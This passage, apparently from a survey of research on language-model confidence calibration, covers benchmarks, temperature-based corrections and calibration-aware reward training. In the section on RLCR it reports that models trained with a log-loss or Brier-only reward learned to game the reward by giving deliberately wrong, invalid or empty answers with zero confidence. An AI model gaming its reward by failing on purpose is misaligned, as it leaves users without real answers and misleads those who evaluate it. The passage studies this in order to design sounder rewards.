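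Michael and colleagues therefore designed a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess. For being within one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

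The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six others.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages almost equally well but differed in their confidence. Reasoning training may not be the only cause of this difference, since some of the other models were also older or smaller. The models' training data may also have included the life tables, and a model that can recall them could calculate the answer.

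The study has gaps in its data as well. The researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe", although these were arguably legitimate expressions of uncertainty.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that difficulty had an even larger effect when models had to answer without a list of options. GPT-4o was right on 90% of trivia questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but on only 35% of a set of much harder factual questions, with an ECE of 0.45. Llama 3 8B was right on 5% of the hard questions, with an ECE of 0.81, so it was highly confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

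When Chhikara listed the right answer with three wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard questions rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.04. A user asking an open question wouldn't have the information in that list. Good calibration on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated when it answers in free text.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning consistently improved both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is cleaner evidence than LifeEval because the model is the same in both conditions.

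This is consistent with the finding that reasoning breaks semantic calibration. Semantic confidence is the share of many sampled answers that agree, and the theory requires the model to predict that share before it starts. But a model states its confidence after reasoning, when it can take into account any difficulties that came up.

Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence once a model has written out its reasoning. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare them with stated confidence, but noticed that a model often names its choice at the end of its reasoning. If it has just written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" as the next token is high even if the reasoning is wrong.

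Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model's tone matches its internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisively models worded each step of their reasoning. They compared these scores with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, based on token probabilities, internal activations and agreement among repeated samples. When they compared models of the same design with and without reasoning training, the training alone did not bring tone and internal confidence closer together.

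The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 87% of the olympiad mathematics problems but only 11% of the expert questions. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores describe single steps, so they need not equal the accuracy of the final answer, but a reader who judged by tone would see little sign that accuracy had dropped so much. The three estimates of internal confidence on the expert questions were 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82, so any measured mismatch depends heavily on which estimate a researcher uses.

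### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

Some of the most recent figures for commercial models come from ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions fall into four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of specific words in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability that each answer was right. A volunteer with internet access also answered every question, with one minute for each.

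The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would have received if its confidence on every question had been its average accuracy.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
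| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, appears not to have been the best calibrated. Its SmoothECE was 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6. This is stronger evidence than their Brier scores, which were tied, or their ECE, which differed by no more than the variation between runs. Claude matched Gemini's Brier score with fewer right answers because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

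Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. This does not by itself show poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% would also do worse, scoring 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than such a constant forecast. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse than one, because it stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for most answers, with little relation to whether they were right.

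Within each model family, the larger models of a generation had lower (better) Brier scores than the smaller ones. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models weren't always better. Flash-Lite, for example, was one of the most recent Google models in the test but did worse than some older models.

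Refusals also affect the results. Some OpenAI and Google models often declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, so its score partly reflects this rule.

Language models show signs of progress on a narrower task, judging whether a text is faithful to its source. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. With the prompts developed for the study, the newer generation's verdicts were more consistent with its stated confidence than those of older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. This consistency is useful, but it does not rule out overconfidence.

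### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models a question from MMLU with one of its four options as the answer. They put the option either in the assistant's message, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how likely the option was to be right. Since they did this for all four options, the answers attributed to the model included many that it would not have chosen.

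All six models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they used stated percentages, and 27 points when they used phrases from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline claim of up to 26% comes from the last figure. The bias varied widely between models. With phrases, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

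The four options are mutually exclusive, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. For answers presented as the user's, the range was 135% to 243%. The models were therefore overconfident about users' answers too, but less so.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. Language models often agree too readily with their users, which might have produced the opposite result. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not be the only cause.

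The bias also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed it on MMLU, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. A program that asks a model to check its own work can therefore get a more cautious estimate by presenting the work as someone else's.

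## How far can a language model's confidence be corrected?

The correction methods for classifiers work unchanged when each answer has a single score. A developer collects answers to a few hundred questions, labels each one right or wrong, and records its score, such as the semantic confidence or the stated percentage. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then fits a function from scores to probabilities. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% turn out to be right 70% of the time, the function turns 95% into 70%. The model doesn't change and still writes "95%", so a program has to replace the number before a user sees it.

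Labels for language models take more work to produce than labels for images, because someone has to judge whether each free-text answer is right. Much of the research on calibrating language models therefore focuses on corrections that need fewer labels, or none from the task at hand.

### Temperature also changes the text

Changing the temperature changes a classifier's confidence but not its answer. If a language model samples its replies at a fitted temperature, the temperature affects both what the model writes and how confident it is. Mattei and Loureiro note that people mostly set a language model's temperature by hand to control how varied its text is, and seldom fit it to labelled data.

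It can even move confidence in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the model gives three wordings of the answer "Paris" probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, and gives "Lyon" 0.35. Suppose each reply starts with a different word, and that word determines the rest of the reply.

| Temperature | Paris, all wordings | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
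| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Raising the temperature to 2 increases the model's confidence in Paris, because flattening the distribution raises the total probability of the answer that can be worded in more ways. Lowering it to 0.25 makes Lyon the model's usual answer.

High temperatures can also ruin generated text. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 50,000 tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers the first token's probability to about 0.01. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, but a temperature that calibrates a model's choice among four option letters may still be far too high for writing sentences.

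There are two ways to correct a language model's confidence with a fitted temperature without changing how it writes. One is to apply the temperature only to the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, or to "yes" and "no" when the model judges its own answer. The other is to let the model write at its normal temperature and then recompute the token probabilities of the finished text at the fitted one. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method for free-text answers.

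### One temperature per task

The best temperature differs between tasks, and a new task usually has no labels. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) train a small network to predict the best temperature for a task. The network takes the language model's internal activations for a question as input and outputs a number. The average of these numbers over many questions from a task is that task's temperature. They train the network on labelled questions from other tasks to minimise log loss at the predicted temperatures. For a new task, the network needs only the questions.

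The main test used Llama 2 Chat 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on the 57 subjects of MMLU. For each subject, the researchers trained the network on the other 56.

| Correction | Labels from the tested subject | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.260 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | None | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | None | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject itself | All | 0.062 |

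Most of the improvement comes from lowering confidence by the same amount for every subject, and Thermometer adds a smaller gain. Thermometer also did better than fitting a temperature on a subject's own labels when there were fewer than thirty labels. Predicting a separate temperature for each question worked slightly worse than using one per subject.

For free text, Shen and colleagues had the model judge whether its own answer was correct and applied the temperature to its "yes" or "no". Across six sets of questions, this lowered ECE from 0.127 to 0.065. A single temperature taken from other tasks lowered it to 0.071, and the difference between the two results is within the margin of error.

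### One temperature per token

A single temperature fitted on whole replies mostly reflects ordinary wording, because few tokens in a reply carry the facts. Xie and colleagues therefore add a layer that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They fit it on general instructions with sample replies written by GPT-4. The loss is ordinary log loss when the model's most probable token matches the sample reply. Otherwise, the target is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which lowers confidence.

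For Llama 2 Chat 7B on trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.069, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.187. On questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.507 to 0.197, and a single temperature hardly helped. The researchers used no labels from these tasks.

Other results are less favourable. For the 13-billion-parameter version on trivia, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Accuracy was also unchanged, so the better calibration must have come with worse discrimination. A single temperature gave almost the same ECE, 0.065, and a better Brier score, 0.185. The loss function is also not a proper scoring rule, and how strongly it should push towards the even spread depends on the task, since a stronger push helped on MMLU but hurt on trivia.

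*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) casts further doubt on setting a separate temperature for each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model checks them, so the draft's probabilities should match the larger model's. Choosing the best temperature for each token with hindsight would have helped a great deal, but networks trained to predict those temperatures did no better than one global temperature. Matching another model is a different goal from matching the frequency of right answers, but both require a network to identify which tokens need correcting.

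### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often better calibrated than the assistants built from them, so a developer without labelled data can try to match the assistant's confidence to the base model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, give both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions. They choose the temperature that brings the assistant's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

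Fitting a temperature to match a post-trained model's confidence to its base model's goes wrong when the two models choose different options. Suppose there are two options, and the post-trained model chooses A with confidence 0.95, while the base model gives A only 0.4. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's confidence in A below 0.5, so this question pushes the fitted temperature towards infinity. The base model's 0.4 may also be too low, because post-training usually makes a model more accurate. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

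On MMLU, DACA cut the ECE of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting a temperature on labels cut it to 9.7%, but with only a few labelled questions per subject. DACA can also use a different model as the reference. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right. A base model that is calibrated over all questions may therefore be underconfident on the questions where the two models agree. The method also fits its temperature only on those questions, but applies it to the ones where the models disagree as well.

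*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) brings these questions back with smaller weights. For each question, it divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by the base model's probability for its own choice. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other base models. If the base model gives 0.36 to the post-trained model's choice and 0.40 to its own, the ratio is 0.9. If the average in the other base models is 0.8, the question's weight is 0.72. Questions where the models agree keep a weight of 1. On medical questions, the average ECE over twelve models was 5.07%, compared with 6.65% for DACA. About a third of that improvement came from one small model.

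Both methods need a fixed list of options, though DACA can also correct a model's yes/no judgement of its own free-text answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles free text directly. It feeds the post-trained model's reply into the base model and uses the average probability the base model gives to the reply's tokens as the confidence. To save compute, a second version trains a linear map from the post-trained model's activations to the base model's, which avoids running the base model on every reply. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions.

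| Question set | Own token probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

Rereading by the base model always helped, but it left large errors on three of the four sets. Across three models and these four sets, the temperature fitted on labels gave a lower ECE than rereading did in eleven of twelve cases. The theory that base models are calibrated doesn't imply that rereading should do better, because it concerns the total probability of a meaning, whereas the average token probability also depends on how predictable the wording is.

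The approach may not extend to reasoning models. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence taken from base models is poorly calibrated for these models. This is likely because the written reasoning often already names the answer, which inflates the answer's token probability.

### Agreement between two replies

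Zollo and colleagues use the model's agreement with itself instead. They sample two replies to each unlabelled question and record a 1 if the final answers match and a 0 if they don't. Isotonic regression then maps the first reply's score, such as its token probability, to the frequency of a match. A single match or mismatch is a noisy measure for one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is an unbiased estimate of how often the model repeats its answer. Once the mapping is fitted, the model needs to write only one reply to each new question.

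The researchers prove that the result becomes calibrated to self-agreement as the number of questions grows. Self-agreement can be lower or higher than accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 80% of its replies to every question and its errors are all different, two replies match only 64% of the time, so the corrected confidence is too low. As with semantic confidence, a mistake that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 100%. The method still substantially improved calibration to correctness in tests with nine reasoning models.

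### Different maps for different questions

A correction can be right on average but wrong for each kind of question, like the forecasts for city and rural loan applicants. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) compares questions about the capitals of US states with requests for academic citations in functional analysis. If a model gives both kinds a score of 0.7 but is right on 95% of the capitals and 45% of the citations, a separate correction for each kind would change the scores to 0.95 and 0.45.

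*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) develops binned corrections that aim to calibrate confidence within each group of questions and answers. The guarantees hold for any data distribution. Each group needs enough labelled answers of its own, so finer groups make the correction more specific but noisier.

| Method | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|
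| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | Right/wrong labels from the task | Only the score |
| Separate maps for groups | Right/wrong labels from every group | The score and a way to assign groups |
| Thermometer | Right answers from other tasks | Activations and token probabilities |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | None from the task, but sample replies to general instructions | Activations and token probabilities |
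| DACA and SupportCal | None | Option probabilities and one or more base models |
| BaseCal | None | The reply and the model's own base version |
| Agreement between two replies | None | A score and a second reply to each fitting question |

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

None of these corrections can add information that the score lacks, so making the confidence more informative requires a different score or further training.

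The usual reward in reasoning training works against calibration. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, and "I don't know" gets 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

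R = z − (q − z)².

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. For an answer with success probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so for any given answer, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. These are the two parts of the paper's theorem. Guessing is still rewarded, because p² is never negative, but the model gets the full p² only if its stated confidence matches the guess's chance of being right.

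Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here. The table compares average rewards.

| Chance that the answer is right | Stated confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −∞ |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log loss, a model that gives its best answer and honestly states a confidence of 0.6 loses 0.07 on average. It could avoid this loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Failing deliberately in this way scores better than an honest attempt when the model's chance of being right is below about 0.65.

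Damani and colleagues show that, to keep a model from gaining by deliberately answering wrong, the penalty for a right answer must never exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence q by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds a reward of 1. For log loss, it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Even a bounded penalty can be too large. If the Brier penalty were doubled, an honest answer with a success probability of 0.4 would earn 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

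The researchers tested this with a game in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and then predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer. With log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration perfect. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the model trained with log loss did not learn to fail on purpose and did only slightly worse than RLCR, perhaps because a model that rarely fails on purpose has little chance to discover that failing earns more reward.

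### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

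| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

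The ordinary model's ECE equals its error rate in both settings because its stated confidence was near 100% for almost everything. RLCR nearly eliminated the measured calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other questions it cut ECE by more than half, but an average gap of 0.21 is still too large for a user to treat the stated confidences as accurate probabilities.

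The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Rewarding the confidence alone was less successful. With only the Brier penalty as a reward, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. When the researchers applied this reward only to the analysis and confidence, the model stayed accurate, and its ECE of 0.08 showed that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But its AUROC was 0.53, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

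Results for other models and tasks were weaker than the headline figure. RLCR lowered HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 in that subject, but the classifier had the better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. A classifier trained on the Brier score was also nearly as well calibrated as RLCR on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.27 against 0.25. In that case, RLCR's practical advantage is needing only one model.

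### ConfTuner

A developer may want better stated confidence without another round of reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a finished assistant on the numbers it writes. After the model has answered, they read off the probability q_i that it would write each confidence i from 0 to 100%, and minimise

loss = Σ q_i · (z − i/100)²,

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, the average loss for writing i is (p − i/100)² plus a constant. The total is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p, which is the theorem that Li and colleagues prove. For a success probability of two thirds, that number is 67%. The loss applies only to the confidence, so the model can't improve it by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

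They trained three assistants on HotpotQA. The last two columns average ECE over four other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Elsewhere before | Elsewhere after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

The loss is proper for all three models, but Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the task it was trained on. The theorem describes the best possible model, which fine-tuning may not reach. These figures can't show whether ConfTuner or RLCR is better, because the two studies started from different versions of the models and used different test questions.

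### RL-ARC

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the overconfidence that RLCR leaves on unfamiliar tasks. Their model states one confidence in its reasoning, r, and another in its answer, q. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty, which is

- a · (q − r)² if the answer is right, and
- b · r² if it is wrong,

where a and b set the strength of each part. The first part discourages high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts, and the second discourages trust in reasoning that led to a mistake.

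Together the two parts give up RLCR's guarantee. With a = b, the best reasoning confidence is r = pq, and the best answer confidence is then

q = p / (1 + a · p(1 − p)),

which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. With a = 0.5 and a success probability of 0.6, the model earns most by stating 0.54. Such a reward would make an ideal model underconfident, but it can help a model that is otherwise overconfident.

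The table shows results for models trained on mathematics and tested on six sets of other questions.

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE and slightly higher accuracy for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, AUROC was barely above chance, and the Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always stating 50%. Its ECE was lower because it was less confident in general. An ablation supports this, since the penalty on wrong answers alone brought ECE down to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone left it at 0.21. The results for Qwen3-8B are more encouraging because its confidence also separated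 right answers from wrong ones a little better.

### Training for long replies

A reply of several paragraphs makes many claims, and the model chooses which ones. If each claim earned RLCR's reward separately and the rewards were added up, a model that reported its confidence honestly could increase its total by making more claims. Ten trivial statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct, would earn 9.8. Averaging the rewards instead would favour a reply with a single safe claim.

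In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score a text by the forecasts it allows a reader to make, rather than scoring its claims directly. If a biography says that its subject was probably born in Leeds, a reader can answer a question about the birthplace with a probability, which a proper scoring rule can grade. A claim that helps with no question adds nothing to the reward, and a confident error lowers it by misleading the reader.

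In one study, researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with expressions of confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance, and then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led readers to good forecasts. Readers' forecasts were better calibrated than those based on text from models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate. The training used another language model as the reader, so the result depends on how that model interprets words like "probably", which human readers may interpret differently.

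### Carrying the correction to a new task

A language model's corrected confidence, like a classifier's, can fail on cases unlike those used for fitting or training. Averages over several test sets can hide this. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Damani and colleagues' ordinary model looked well calibrated only because it was nearly always confident and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

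The signs that distinguish right answers from wrong ones can change too. Lee and Lee trained a separate estimator to predict when Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics but only 0.57 on other subjects. Thermometer predicts one number for a whole task, which is easier. It still worked when Shen and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks, and when they did the reverse.

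AUROC on the new task indicates how much a few new labels could help. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 on other tasks, so its stated confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled answers from the new task could remove much of the remaining overconfidence without losing that information. The Qwen2.5-7B models that Lee and Lee trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54, so the same method could do little more than move every confidence close to the average accuracy.

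## What does calibration mean when several answers are right?

The tests in the previous sections mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. That works for the capital of Australia, but many questions have several right answers. Suppose someone asks a thousand people to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and 600 say Elsa and 400 say Anna. Both are right. A language model that matches these people says Elsa in 60% of its sampled replies and Anna in 40%, so its semantic confidence is 0.6. Now suppose a tester has a large set of questions that all follow this pattern.

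Whether the model is calibrated depends on how the tester marks its answers. The table compares the model with a second one that always gives the more popular answer.

| Reference | Accuracy of the leading answer | Model that answers 60/40 | Model that always gives the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer of one person, drawn at random | 60% | Calibrated | Overconfident by 0.4 |
| The majority's answer | 100% | Underconfident by 0.4 | Calibrated |
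| Either answer accepted | 100% | Underconfident by 0.4 | Calibrated |

The verdicts differ between rows because the rows concern different events. The probability that a random person says Elsa is 0.6, while the probability that Elsa is an acceptable answer is 1. A model that says Elsa 60% of the time and states 100% confidence that Elsa is acceptable is calibrated for both events. Whether 0.6 is too low depends on which event the tester specifies.

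### When annotators disagree

The same conflict appears in ordinary classification when the people who label the data disagree. In ChaosNLI, a hundred people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) constructed an ideal forecaster that outputs the exact share of votes for each label. Its top label always matches the majority, but its confidence averages only about 75%, so its ECE is 0.25. RoBERTa, fine-tuned for this task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the ideal forecaster.

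Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities f with the human shares π, item by item:

- The entropy error, H(f) − H(π), shows whether the model is as undecided as people are.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as people do.
- The distribution error, ½ · Σ |f_c − π_c|, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match.

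A model that reversed the *Frozen* shares, giving Elsa 40% and Anna 60%, would have an entropy error of zero, but it would rank the two answers in the wrong order and have a distribution error of 0.2. The model that always says Elsa has a distribution error of 0.4.

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had almost none, because a single temperature lowers confidence on every item, including those where people mostly agree. Baan and colleagues also made forecasts from just 20 of the hundred votes, and these were much closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa's predictions before or after scaling.

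The paper's title goes too far, since calibration against the majority is meaningful for someone who wants to know how likely most people are to agree. The proposed measures also need many labels per item. With only one, the distribution error becomes the absolute difference, which rewards exaggeration, even though Baan and colleagues call the distribution error a proper scoring rule. Even with a hundred votes, a share of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that such shares can depend on how the annotation was organised, and that noise in the shares can hide small differences between models.

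### Uncertainty scores on questions with several answers

Measures such as semantic entropy predict errors fairly well when a question has one right answer. To study what happens otherwise, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, split the average log loss of a model's answer probabilities p into two parts:

average log loss = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

Here p\* is the target distribution, the spread of answers that the model should match. Its entropy H(p\*) measures the variety among right answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from p\*.

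With one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have given much to the right answer, so high entropy guarantees a large divergence. This is no longer true when there are several right answers. The model that answers 60/40 has an entropy of 0.67. If the target is also 60/40, the divergence is zero. If the only right answer were Anna, to which the model gives 0.4, the divergence would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no score calculated from them alone can tell the cases apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

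They tested it on two sets of questions, estimating each target by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. The *Frozen* question is from these sets, and its 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna give a target of 67/33. The table shows how often an uncertainty score picked from a pair the question with the larger divergence, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six models, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The ensembles used for disagreement combine the three designs.

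| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several, 468 questions | Several, 2,553 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe of activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the questions with the most varied answers, high uncertainty scores even tended to go with smaller divergences.

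These divergences are not factual errors, however. A model that names Anna half the time is further from the Wikipedia target than one that names her a third of the time, although neither ever gives a wrong answer. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used a more practical standard, counting an answer as correct if it matched any accepted one. They also found that uncertainty scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions. Telling the error predictor which questions were ambiguous improved its results, but ambiguity is hard to detect automatically. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, and the best internal signal reached 0.73.

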